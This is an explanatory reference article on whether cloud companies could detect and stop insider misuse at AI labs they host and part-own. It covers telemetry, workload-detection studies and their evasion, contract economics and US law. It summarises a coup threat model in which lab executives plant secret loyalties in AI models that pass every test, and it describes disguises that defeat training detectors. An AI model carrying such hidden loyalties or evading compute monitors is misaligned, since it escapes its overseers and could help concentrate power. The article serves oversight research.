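# Would cloud companies police misuse by insiders at the AI labs they host and part-own?

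## What a compute owner can see of a lab's work, and what it can do

Cloud companies rent out computers over a network, by the hour or for years at a time. A few that are far larger than the rest, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Developers train and run the most capable AI models on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. Chips and buildings on that scale cost so much up front that many developers rent them. The compute owner is the company that owns and runs the data centre, whether or not it is a hyperscaler. If it also invests in the developer or sells the developer's models, the developer is its partner lab. OpenAI has been a partner lab of Microsoft, and Anthropic of both Amazon and Google.

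People inside a lab can use models months before outsiders can, sometimes with few of the public version's safeguards. Insider misuse is when a lab's leaders or staff use those models, or the lab's computing, for purposes that the lab's rules, its board or the law forbid. Examples are an engineer running a private job on company machines and a chief executive using the company's best model for personal political ends. A compute owner can see enough of a lab's work to notice some of this. No case has become public in which a compute owner caught a lab's leaders doing it, so any account of what an owner would do has to rest partly on inference from what it could know.

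### Why someone else's data centre might matter

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the most serious version of the problem. In its scenario, AI systems surpass top human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. A few executives demand unmonitored access to these systems, citing productivity or legal liability, and steer more of the lab's chips towards their own projects. As AI takes over the research, they replace the researchers. They can then order the systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to them. Those successors would pass every test, and might end up running government offices and military equipment. Or the executives can use their exclusive access directly, to break into military systems or design weapons. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues share part of this worry in *AI Behind Closed Doors*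 (2025). They warn that when a company uses its most advanced systems only internally, power can build up without anyone outside detecting it.

Davidson does not think lab insiders could easily seize power using secretly loyal AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he grants that a lab has exclusive access to its own models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in their development to get it. But a secret loyalty would have to survive tests that nobody has invented yet, perhaps run five years later on a stored copy of the model. The group would also have to keep control of the hundreds of different AI systems that an army's equipment will depend on.

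Anyone who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help. Forethought fears that with AI workers, such refusals would no longer stop a takeover. But a lab that rents its machines still depends on the data centre's staff, whom the lab's leaders do not employ. The staff control the power supply and the network, and they keep records that nobody at the lab can delete, so a scheme that needs months of computing leaves months of records. Forethought argues that outsiders can more easily notice abuse and step in when they know who is using AI systems, for what and with how much compute. Its list of suitable outsiders includes legislators, officials and auditors, but not compute owners. However, it does favour "encouraging vertical disintegration", which means keeping the stages of AI production in separate companies, and renting compute does that to a degree.

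The restraint has gaps. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, so no outside compute owner can restrain its leaders. Where two separate companies have close financial ties, both gain from rapid progress, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says this gives them "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting".

### The signals an owner already has

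Heim and colleagues give the fullest account of what data compute owners collect. They drew on privacy policies and on interviews with commercial providers, which ended in February 2024. Providers' practices may have changed since then, but the physical and commercial reasons for collecting the data have not.

An owner's firmest evidence comes from billing and machine assignment. It knows which machines it has set aside for a customer and for how long, because it charges for them, and the customer can hardly falsify this. The owner can estimate how much computing the customer could have done by multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the time and by the share of that peak that real work achieves. Heim and colleagues apply this method to a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a US executive order, in force until January 2025, required developers to report. They estimate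 that the run would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days at 34% of peak. That looks too high. Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds, so the run needs about 1.29 × 10^19 operations a second. If an H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, it delivers some 336 trillion at 34%, so the run needs roughly 38,000 chips. The owner cannot tell from either figure whether the customer ran one huge job or a thousand small ones.

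Network traffic narrows that down. Machines that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job. Large training runs produce regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic with the internet, whereas a model in public use receives questions and sends answers all day. A powerful model that served only a handful of people inside the lab would presumably show up as heavy computing with little outside traffic. But a lot of ordinary research, such as testing a model or having it generate training data, would look the same.

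Power draw shows whether machines are busy or idle, and its pattern over time can show more, though power use is not proportional to the work done. Counters built into each chip record details such as how hard its cores and memory are working, but only some owners collect this data. A customer can reshape its jobs to mislead anyone who watches power, traffic or counters, though Heim and colleagues expect this to reduce performance.

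### Telling one kind of job from another

Workload classification means inferring from such signals what kind of job a customer is running. The older studies cited by Heim and colleagues were about 95% accurate, mostly on jobs that the researchers had run themselves and that nobody was trying to hide. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if every false alarm went to a regulator. Work from 2026 examines the harder case of a customer who tries to disguise a job.

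In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine standard counters on Nvidia chips once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. They then tried to evade it over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip's clock, imitating cryptocurrency mining, or slipping a little training in between long stretches of inference (the everyday use of a finished model). They retrained the classifier after each round. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings and pause training whenever detection became more likely. The retrained classifier caught between 43% and 87% of disguises of this kind that it had not seen before. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, with at least 99.6% detected. Energy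 use helps reveal training, because learning from a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as only processing it, and no disguise removes that difference.

Software reads the counters, so whoever controls the software can forge the readings or replay old ones. In an ordinary cloud contract the owner controls the lower layers and can trust the readings, but a large lab that rents whole machines and runs its own system software on them may be able to cheat. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe onto the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in the classifier's training data. They also tried four disguises. The hardest to detect mixed light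 fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small part of the model, into a stream of inference. A classifier that had not been trained on this disguise caught it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% once they added a rule that detects the brief dip in power when the model updates. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%.

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how well a single meter at the building's supply could detect training. About once a second, the chips finish a burst of calculation and pause to exchange results, so the building's power draw pulses at that rate. The rate drifts as chips overheat or slow down, and the method tracks that drift, whereas a search for one fixed frequency would lose the pulse. In five-minute recordings, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training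 runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of eight disguises, only wildly varying the amount of work in each step defeated it. Even then, the method had at least an 87% chance of detecting the run over a full day, and in small-scale tests the disguised run needed roughly two to nearly four times the compute to learn as much.

An owner could find these results encouraging, since it already controls the building and has the meters that the researchers imagined a government installing. But there is little evidence at the scale that matters. Kimpson and colleagues simulated their power traces, Gargiulo and Kulp measured one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with no more than eight chips. More important for insider misuse, all of this work is designed to detect training, which a lab does every day with its owner's full knowledge.

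### What stays hidden

Compute owners do not see customer content, which includes the code, the data, the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and everything the model writes. Owners promise in their contracts not to look, with narrow exceptions, and they design their systems so that staff normally cannot. Without that access, an owner cannot tell which model is running, what data went into it or what anyone has asked it to do. The purpose of the work is even harder to determine. A model uses power in much the same way whether it is looking for weaknesses in military software or in the lab's own, and the people using it may have described both jobs as security research.

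Confidential computing hides more of a lab's work from the compute owner. Many recent chips, including the H100, contain a sealed area in which code and data are unreadable even to the machine's owner, so a curious employee can't read them and the owner can't reveal them under a government order. The customer decides what to reveal and to whom. This can also help oversight, because a lab could prove to its compute owner that it had run a certain safety test, or had kept a certain data set out of training, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use. The proofs also need the customer's cooperation, and people with something to hide can be expected to use the sealed area without offering proof. The owner can still see the bill, the hours of machine time and the power the chips draw.

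An owner could technically learn more than the type of job, though doing so would mean spying on its own customer. Gargiulo and Kulp list attacks in which researchers used physical traces of this kind to recover a model's architecture and weights, and even users' text.

### Misuse against the lab, and misuse by those who run it

What a compute owner can see and do depends largely on who the insider is. One case is an employee who misuses the lab's resources against the lab itself, for example by mining cryptocurrency on its chips or copying its weights to an outside server. The signs can be quite easy to see from outside, because mining is not AI work and a large transfer to an unfamiliar address is a common sign of theft. The owner can alert the lab's security team, which will want to know because the lab is the victim, and both companies want the same outcome.

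When the people who run a lab misuse its compute, the compute owner sees nothing unusual. The job runs under the lab's own account, with valid passwords, on machines the lab has paid for, and someone with the authority to assign chips has assigned them. The owner's customer is a company, and a company acts through its leaders, so to the owner, their instructions are the customer's instructions. If the owner asks what a job is for, the answer will come from the people it suspects or from someone who reports to them.

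A lab's leaders do not need to hide that they are training models, because they are allowed to train, fine-tune and experiment as they please. They could put a secret loyalty into a model during what looks like a normal round of fine-tuning. The evasion studies, by contrast, assume a customer who is forbidden to train models and sacrifices much of its speed to hide that it is doing so. The leaders' use of the lab's own models may also break no rule. Stix and colleagues found that governance of the internal use of highly advanced systems "appears absent", and they recommend that labs write down who may use such systems and under what conditions. Until a lab does, a compute owner has little to judge the lab's activity against.

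Colleagues are better placed than any compute owner to catch this second kind, because they can read logs and question the models. But in Forethought's scenario, the leaders have shut most colleagues out.

### An illustration with 20,000 chips

In a hypothetical example, a lab rents 1,000,000 chips from one compute owner, and a small group at the top of the lab takes 20,000 of them for 30 days. That is 14.4 million chip-hours, or 2% of the lab's capacity for the month. If the chips are H100s running at 34% of their peak, the group can perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of the amount that the US government once considered large enough to report.

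| Signal | What the owner would record | Would it stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | The same bill, since the lab pays for all million chips anyway | No |
| Machine assignment | The same machines, in the same customer's hands | No, unless the group asks for a separate block |
| Network traffic | 20,000 chips that exchange data mostly with each other | Hardly, among many jobs of that size |
| Power draw | No change if the chips were busy before, at most about 2% more if they were idle | Only if the chips have a meter of their own |
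| Chip counters | Training or inference | No, since the lab rents the chips for both |

The results for power monitoring are strong, but in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the training run to be found takes 90% of the AI computing power behind the meter. Four smaller training runs, at 1.25% each, form part of the background. If one meter covered all million chips, the group's 20,000 would be 2% of the total, close to the size of those background runs. A 2% change in the total would not alarm anyone either, because temperature alone can shift the speed of a training run by 1–2% in a day. If the 20,000 chips filled a building of their own, the meter there could easily identify a training run, but that would not reveal misuse, because training AI is an AI lab's normal work.

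An owner calls use anomalous when it departs from what the owner expects and has no evident explanation, so the owner first needs to know what to expect. It could ask its largest customers to declare what each big block of machines is for and check the declarations against the signals, as Heim and colleagues suggest. A block declared for serving the public but used all month for training would then attract attention. The group could avoid this by declaring "research", which would be true. The most likely sign of misuse is a request in the business records, such as a support ticket for a fenced-off network for a few named users, or an email asking the owner's engineers to bypass the usual contacts when they have questions. Neither would prove misuse, because labs have good security reasons for both.

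### From a question to a cut-off

If the owner still becomes suspicious, its mildest option is to ask the lab for an explanation, as a bank asks a client about an odd transfer. Asking takes little effort and will settle most cases in which an employee has diverted resources, but if the lab's leaders are behind the job, it will warn them.

The owner can bypass the lab's executives and tell the lab's board. Unlike the owner, directors can demand the logs and have someone read them, and in most companies they can dismiss the chief executive. But they will want a reason to act, and knowing only that 2% of the lab's chips are running something unidentified is a weak one.

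The owner's next step is to report the customer to the authorities, who may have legal powers to obtain both records and content. Heim and colleagues envision this step for cases where a customer's account of its work does not match what the owner observes. A report is harder to take back than a phone call to a director, and it exposes the customer's affairs based on signals that, for this kind of misuse, are nearly always ambiguous.

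An owner can also throttle the lab by slowing its access or withdrawing some of its chips until the lab answers its questions. But the lab decides which jobs run on which machines, so its leaders can keep a suspicious job running. Suppose the lab has a million chips. If the owner withdraws 20,000 at random, the leaders can cut another project's share. If the owner instead switches off the machines it was worried about, they can move the job to the remaining 980,000.

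Last, the compute owner can cut the lab off. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible, and owners routinely do it to ordinary customers. In 2024, an owner needed to see the customer's code or data to block one model and leave the rest running. So the one measure certain to stop the group, at least until the lab found machines elsewhere, would also stop everything else the lab runs there, including the service its paying customers use.

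## The money at stake: Amazon, Google and Anthropic

A cloud company that cuts off a lab it hosts loses a customer, and if it owns part of the lab, it also damages its own investment. The sums are public for Anthropic, which had to publish a prospectus describing its finances, contracts and risks to investors in order to first sell shares to the public on 19 November 2026.

### Amazon and Google as shareholders

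After the IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%. At the offer price of $83 a share, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two companies had invested roughly $51 billion, so their combined paper profit was about $260 billion.

Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. If all of them converted, Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic, and the extra shares would be worth $128 billion at the offer price. A 12% cap on Amazon's ownership, probably based on a different count of shares, prevents this unless Amazon waives it. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued everything it held in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on 30 September. That is more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with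 Amazon over ten years, so Amazon has more to lose as an investor than as a supplier.

### Anthropic as a customer

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, "regardless of actual usage". If it uses less, it pays the difference. It has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion on similar terms.

Anthropic's minimum payments are small for companies of this size. Spread evenly over the contract, they equal about 1.5% of Amazon's yearly revenue and about 4% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent. They matter more to the cloud businesses. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Amazon's $110 billion equals about 19% of its cloud backlog (services customers have contracted for but not yet received).

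The hyperscalers also sell Anthropic's models, called Claude, to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. From January to September 2026, sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in roughly $15 billion of Anthropic's revenue of about $33 billion. That share, about 44%, was up from 11% in 2023. An owner that shut down Anthropic's machines could therefore interrupt a product its own customers pay for.

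Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It worries that the partners will favour their own models or keep scarce chips for themselves. The same ties would also make it harder for a partner to act against Anthropic's leaders.

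### Who can end the contracts

Anthropic can leave any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic can also drop any part of the Microsoft agreement for which Microsoft has not delivered the machines.

The 33 documents Anthropic attached to its October filing do not include a cloud hosting contract, so investors cannot learn from them on what grounds Amazon or Google may suspend the service, or how much warning they must give. The documents, which Rijo (2026) lists in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, do include financing agreements with both companies, but Anthropic blacked out many of the figures.

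The public terms make it fairly safe for an owner to ask questions. Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the machines, so it can't punish a supplier for asking by moving that spending elsewhere. It could still withhold later orders. It has committed to another $125–150 billion of capacity on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, some of it from Google itself, and will presumably need more after that.

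Cutting the lab off is much riskier. If the suspicion proved false, the cut-off might count as a serious breach, which could release Anthropic from the rest of its minimum spending. The contract would survive, though, if the owner remedied the breach in time, presumably by restoring the service.

### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures are rougher. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed AI computing contracts at face value. It lists OpenAI's October 2025 commitment to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which is more than twice Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon. Oracle, a smaller cloud company, has about $300 billion in such contracts, all from OpenAI.

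Amazon has $248 billion of contracts from Anthropic and OpenAI together. If Anthropic's part is the $110 billion minimum, OpenAI's is about $138 billion. Amazon has also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the Queenie Blog. Amazon is therefore partly hedged against a scandal at Anthropic, because some of the customers who left would go to OpenAI.

The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that in spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2 trillion combined backlog of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. An owner that lost one of them as a customer could rent the chips to others while chips are scarce, but it would struggle to find another customer willing to sign a decade-long contract of this size.

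### SpaceX's shorter lease

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns his AI business, which makes the Grok models. In May 2026 it began renting machines in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic. Under the first published terms, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

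Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged their deal. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. The 90-day clause remains, but neither company can use it until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| Compute owner | Stake in Anthropic | Contracted spending | Average per year | Share of the owner's revenue |
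|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110.0 billion | $11.0 billion | 1.5% |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion | $16.5 billion | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | A shareholder | At least $44.9 billion | $6.7 billion | 2.1% |
| SpaceX | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion | About $37 billion at the full rate | 34.5% in the third quarter of 2026 |

The last figure comes from *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed "Customer B" in SpaceX's accounts. SpaceX depends on Anthropic's rent far more than Amazon or Google does, but it told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". If SpaceX needed three months to find a new tenant, it would lose about $9.3 billion in rent at the full rate.

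The notice clause lets SpaceX end the contract without accusing anyone or proving anything, an option the other owners may lack. But the 90-day notice period is too long to stop a month-long job like the one in the 20,000-chip example.

Musk has also claimed a faster remedy, writing on X shortly after the deal that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Willison quotes the post and comments that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. The condition was not in the press release, and nobody has confirmed that it is in the contract, as Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, and Euronews (2026) point out. Even if it is, the wording covers harm done by the AI and might not cover a chief executive who merely asked the AI for advice.

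### A simple model of the owner's decision

The following model is this reference's own. It treats the compute owner as a company that weighs only its own money, and it uses five quantities:

- q is the chance that the suspicion is right.
- L is the owner's own loss from the misuse, such as a fall in the value of its shares.
- P is the penalty it can expect for having stayed silent.
- G is what it gains if the misuse succeeds.
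- C is the cost of acting.

If the owner stays silent and the suspicion is right, it gains G but loses L and P. On average, then, silence is worth q × (G − L − P). If the owner acts, it pays C. The model assumes that acting stops the misuse, so that L, P and G all disappear, and that the owner pays C whether or not the suspicion was right. Acting is therefore better when

q × (L + P − G) > C.

Suppose Amazon thinks there is a 5% chance that Anthropic's leaders are misusing its models, and that a cut-off would cost Amazon $20 billion, about what it would lose if Anthropic's share price fell by 10% ($16 billion) and four months of minimum spending disappeared (nearly $4 billion). To justify a cut-off, L + P − G would then have to exceed $400 billion. Amazon's shares, the additional shares it could get from its notes, and Anthropic's minimum spending add up to $399 billion. Even if the misuse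 were certain to destroy all of that, a 5% suspicion would not justify the cut-off without a penalty for silence.

A private enquiry is far cheaper. If it costs $0.1 billion in staff time, legal advice and ill will, L + P − G only has to reach $2 billion to justify it. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose that much if Anthropic's price fell by about 1.2%. The table shows how large L + P − G must be at other levels of suspicion.

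| Chance that the suspicion is right | Private enquiry ($0.1 billion) | Cut-off ($20 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $2,000 billion |
| 5% | $2 billion | $400 billion |
| 25% | $0.4 billion | $80 billion |
| 50% | $0.2 billion | $40 billion |

An owner that follows the model will readily ask questions but almost never cut a lab off on weak evidence. It may still reach a cut-off in stages. If the answer to a private enquiry raised its suspicion from 5% to 50%, the bar for a cut-off would fall from $400 billion to $40 billion. But the answer is less reliable when the lab's leaders are the suspects, because they also write it.

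The assumption that acting stops the misuse is plausible for a cut-off and weak for an enquiry. If an action works only with chance s, and an owner that has acted escapes the penalty even when the action fails, the condition becomes

q × (P + s × (L − G)) > C.

The owner now avoids the whole penalty by acting, even if the action is useless. At a 5% suspicion, an expected penalty of just over $2 billion would make the owner send its $0.1 billion enquiry even if it had no chance of working. A penalty for silence could therefore lead owners to send many letters that protect themselves without stopping any misuse.

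The model also leaves out losses to everyone else. If a lab's leaders used its AI models to rig an election, most of the harm would fall on people who don't own part of the lab or rent computers to it. L does not include their losses, which affect the owner's decision only through P, or if the owner cares about something besides money.

### When shares encourage silence

A cloud company that part-owns a lab has a good reason to stop misuse *against* the lab. If an employee stole Anthropic's model weights and the share price fell by 10%, Amazon would lose $16 billion. If Amazon put the chance of such a theft at 5%, its expected loss would be $0.8 billion, eight times the assumed cost of an enquiry.

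But the same stake raises the cost of acting in public. An announcement that Amazon had cut off Anthropic, or reported its chief executive to the authorities, would itself push down the lab's share price, and Amazon would bear part of the loss. A shareholder should therefore prefer raising concerns privately to acting in public, even when the private approach is less likely to work.

Some misuse makes the lab richer. Suppose Anthropic's leaders secretly used an unreleased model to break into a competitor's systems and copy its research, and this raised Anthropic's share price by 10%. Amazon would gain $16 billion, and its income from rent and from fees on Claude sales might grow too. If Amazon thought there was a 5% chance of such misuse, even a private enquiry would be worth its cost only if L and P together exceeded $18 billion. If G is larger than L and P combined, the owner has no financial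 reason to act, however little acting would cost, and would make more money by helping. The scheme could still be discovered later and send the share price down sharply, so a careful owner would include that risk in L.

In other cases the stake hardly matters. If a chief executive uses the company's best model for a private political campaign, the share price may not move in either direction. L and G are then both close to zero, and the owner's decision depends on P.

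In the extreme case, where the lab's leaders use its models to seize power over a government, the owner's stake could lose its value. Shares are worth something only while courts enforce shareholders' rights, and people who controlled the state would not have to honour those rights. A far-sighted owner would treat such a scheme as a threat to its whole business. But the early stages would look like ordinary commercial success, and the owner would count them as a gain.

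### What an investor without votes can do

All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. The founders together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and generally elect and can remove a majority of the directors.

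Voting would therefore not have helped Amazon and Google much, because 28% cannot outvote 50.1%. An owner that distrusted Anthropic's leaders would do better to approach the trustees, who choose most of the board. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and in the worst case the founders are the people under suspicion.

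Class N shares otherwise carry the same rights as ordinary shares, except for the rules on conversion. In a Delaware company such as Anthropic, shareholders can normally ask to inspect the company's records for a proper purpose and can sue directors on the company's behalf. Both are slow, and a judge would probably want more evidence than an odd pattern of network traffic.

Amazon and Google can also sell their shares. A Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share once an outsider buys it, so its lack of a vote would not deter buyers. But Amazon's stake is worth about twice as much as all the shares Anthropic sold in its public offering, and selling it in a hurry would drive the price down. Amazon could also face a charge of insider trading if it sold because of something it had noticed in its own data centre.

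Amazon and Google have some leverage over Anthropic through money they have not yet paid out. In April 2026, Amazon offered up to $15 billion more, in stages as Anthropic's computing capacity grows. Google offered up to $20 billion, partly conditional on revenue targets. The published conditions concern growth, not conduct, and Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. A threat to withhold the remaining money would therefore put little pressure on it. Losing its machines would be a much more serious threat, so Amazon and Google's power over Anthropic comes mainly from the data centres.

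### Whether a rival would report too readily

Google sells its own Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. Amazon sells models called Nova, and SpaceX has Grok. An owner that also competes with a lab might welcome an excuse to report it. In the model, any benefit from a rival's trouble reduces C. If the benefit is larger than the cost, the owner profits from reporting even on a very weak suspicion.

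Google's stake in Anthropic weakens any incentive to make a false report. If a false report lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, Google would lose $14.7 billion on its stake. If the report also moved a tenth of Anthropic's sales to Gemini, Google would gain $6.8 billion a year in sales, because Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Even if all of that were profit, Google would need more than two years to make up the loss, and it would also have put its Anthropic contract at risk.

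SpaceX has fewer reasons than Amazon or Google to avoid cutting Anthropic off. It has no reported stake in Anthropic, which Musk called "evil" three months before he rented it a data centre. He may also want the machines for himself. In May he wrote that SpaceX "might need it back" if computing became very scarce, as quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Until the notice clause becomes available in 2027, a vague right to reclaim the capacity on grounds of harm would give SpaceX a convenient pretext for doing so. The main deterrent is the loss of Anthropic's rent, which is currently a third of SpaceX's revenue.

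Rivalry can also make an honest report less credible. A board or regulator that hears about misuse from a competitor will wonder about the motive and ask for stronger evidence, which a compute owner rarely has. Rivalry also gives the lab a plausible reason to tell its compute owner very little. Anthropic already warns investors that its cloud partners could learn about its operations in ways that would help their competing products. Its leaders could cite that risk to avoid explaining what 20,000 chips are for, and the owner would have no way to tell whether they were protecting a trade secret or hiding misuse.

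## What law and contracts require of a compute owner that suspects a customer

In the model of the owner's decision, P is the penalty an owner can expect for staying silent. For most misuse of AI, US law currently keeps P close to zero. No federal statute requires a compute owner to look for a customer's misuse of AI models or to report it. A company can be liable for knowingly helping a wrongdoer, but silence alone rarely counts as help. A 1986 privacy law also restricts what the owner may tell the government, and the owner's contracts restrict what it may look at.

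### A duty to report without a duty to search

Americans have no general duty to report a crime they learn about. Someone who knows of a felony and fails to report it commits the federal offence of misprision only if they also take an active step to conceal it.

Online companies have a stricter duty when a crime involves child sexual abuse material. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a provider with actual knowledge of an apparent case to report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse that makes the report available to the police. A provider that learns only that such a crime may be planned or imminent can report it but doesn't have to.

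Under the same statute, providers need not monitor their customers or search for child abuse material. Heim and colleagues cite laws against this material as an example of rules that make compute providers detect and report content, but the US law requires only the reporting. A company that must report what it knows about, but has no duty to search, has some reason not to look. Many consumer services scan for these images anyway by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known pictures, but nobody could compile a similar list for a chief executive's misuse of a model.

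A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. Congress raised these limits in 2024 from $150,000 and $300,000. A fine of this size for not reporting AI misuse would hardly change an owner's calculation, because $1 million is a hundredth of the $100 million assumed in the model for a private enquiry.

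### Whom an owner may tell

The Stored Communications Act limits what companies that offer storage or computer processing to the public, such as cloud companies, may disclose about their customers. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* bars such a company from knowingly disclosing to anyone the contents of what customers keep or process on the company's machines. It also bars the company from giving a government body records about a customer, which would include most of an owner's business records. Both bans have exceptions, and whether a disclosure is legal depends on who receives the information.

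| Recipient | Business records, such as machine hours and support tickets | Customer content |
|---|---|---|
| The lab, including its board | Allowed | Allowed with the lab's consent, which its board could presumably give |
| Another private party, such as a journalist | Allowed by the Act, though usually not by the contract | Generally forbidden without the lab's consent |
| US police or another US government body | Only with the lab's consent, under a legal order, in an emergency, or to protect the owner's own rights or property | The same exceptions, and police may also receive content that the owner found by accident and that appears to concern a crime |

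The Act therefore lets an owner describe a lab's unusual machine use to a newspaper but not to the FBI. The exception for accidental discoveries covers only content. If an engineer came across a file by chance and it described a crime, the engineer's employer could give the police the file but not the billing records showing when the crime took place.

The emergency exception allows the owner to disclose, but doesn't oblige it to, when it believes in good faith that "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. An owner that believed someone at a lab was using a model to design a pathogen could probably use this exception. The exception would be harder to use against the secret loyalties that Forethought fears. While a lab's leaders are still training such a loyalty into a model, nobody is in immediate physical danger, and by the time somebody is, the model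 may already be running in government offices.

An owner may also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. This exception clearly applies if a customer attacks the owner's network. Amazon could argue that its Anthropic shares are property too, but a court would probably read the exception as protecting the cloud service, not the company's investments.

Police can obtain records and content by legal order, such as a subpoena or a warrant. But for anything beyond basic account details, they generally need to give a judge specific grounds, and in a case like this those grounds may be in the records that the owner can't volunteer. The owner could offer a vague tip that names no customer, but that would rarely give police the grounds they need.

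The Act may not cover every compute owner. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to anyone with a credit card, but a company that leases a whole data centre to one or two labs may not be offering a service "to the public". If SpaceX's Memphis site falls outside the Act, only the contract would stop SpaceX from handing Anthropic's records to the government.

### Rules about who the customer is

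On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department published a proposed rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records about them, and report when a foreign person trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. "KYC" stands for "know your customer".

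The identity checks would not have applied if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it, and anyone located in the United States counted as a US person. Anthropic would almost certainly have been exempt, because it is a Delaware company, Amazon and Google are American and each own less than 25%, and the founders, who control the votes, run it from San Francisco.

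One optional part of the proposal came closer to addressing anomalous use. A cloud company could have avoided the identity checks by running a programme to detect "red flags", including suspicious or anomalous account activity. The proposal listed possible responses, such as contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying law enforcement, but the company could also have decided that no response was warranted. The red flags concerned cyberattacks, so they would not have covered a lab leader's private political project.

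The proposed rule is almost certainly not in force. Public comments closed on 29 April 2024. The Department of Commerce (2024) based the proposal on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025, but the older one, on cyberattacks by foreigners, still supports the identity checks. However, the rule is missing from the list of the department's plans in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg did not mention it in its summary of the 2026 agenda either, even among the completed or withdrawn rules. A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026) would order the department to require much the same checks, which would be unnecessary if the department already required them.

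Export controls do impose a narrow duty of this kind. On 19 November 2026, a new rule took effect for data centres that provide large amounts of compute (the threshold equals roughly 760 H100 chips) to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into such a data centre. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. An owner therefore gains nothing by refusing to look, whereas it might under the child abuse law.

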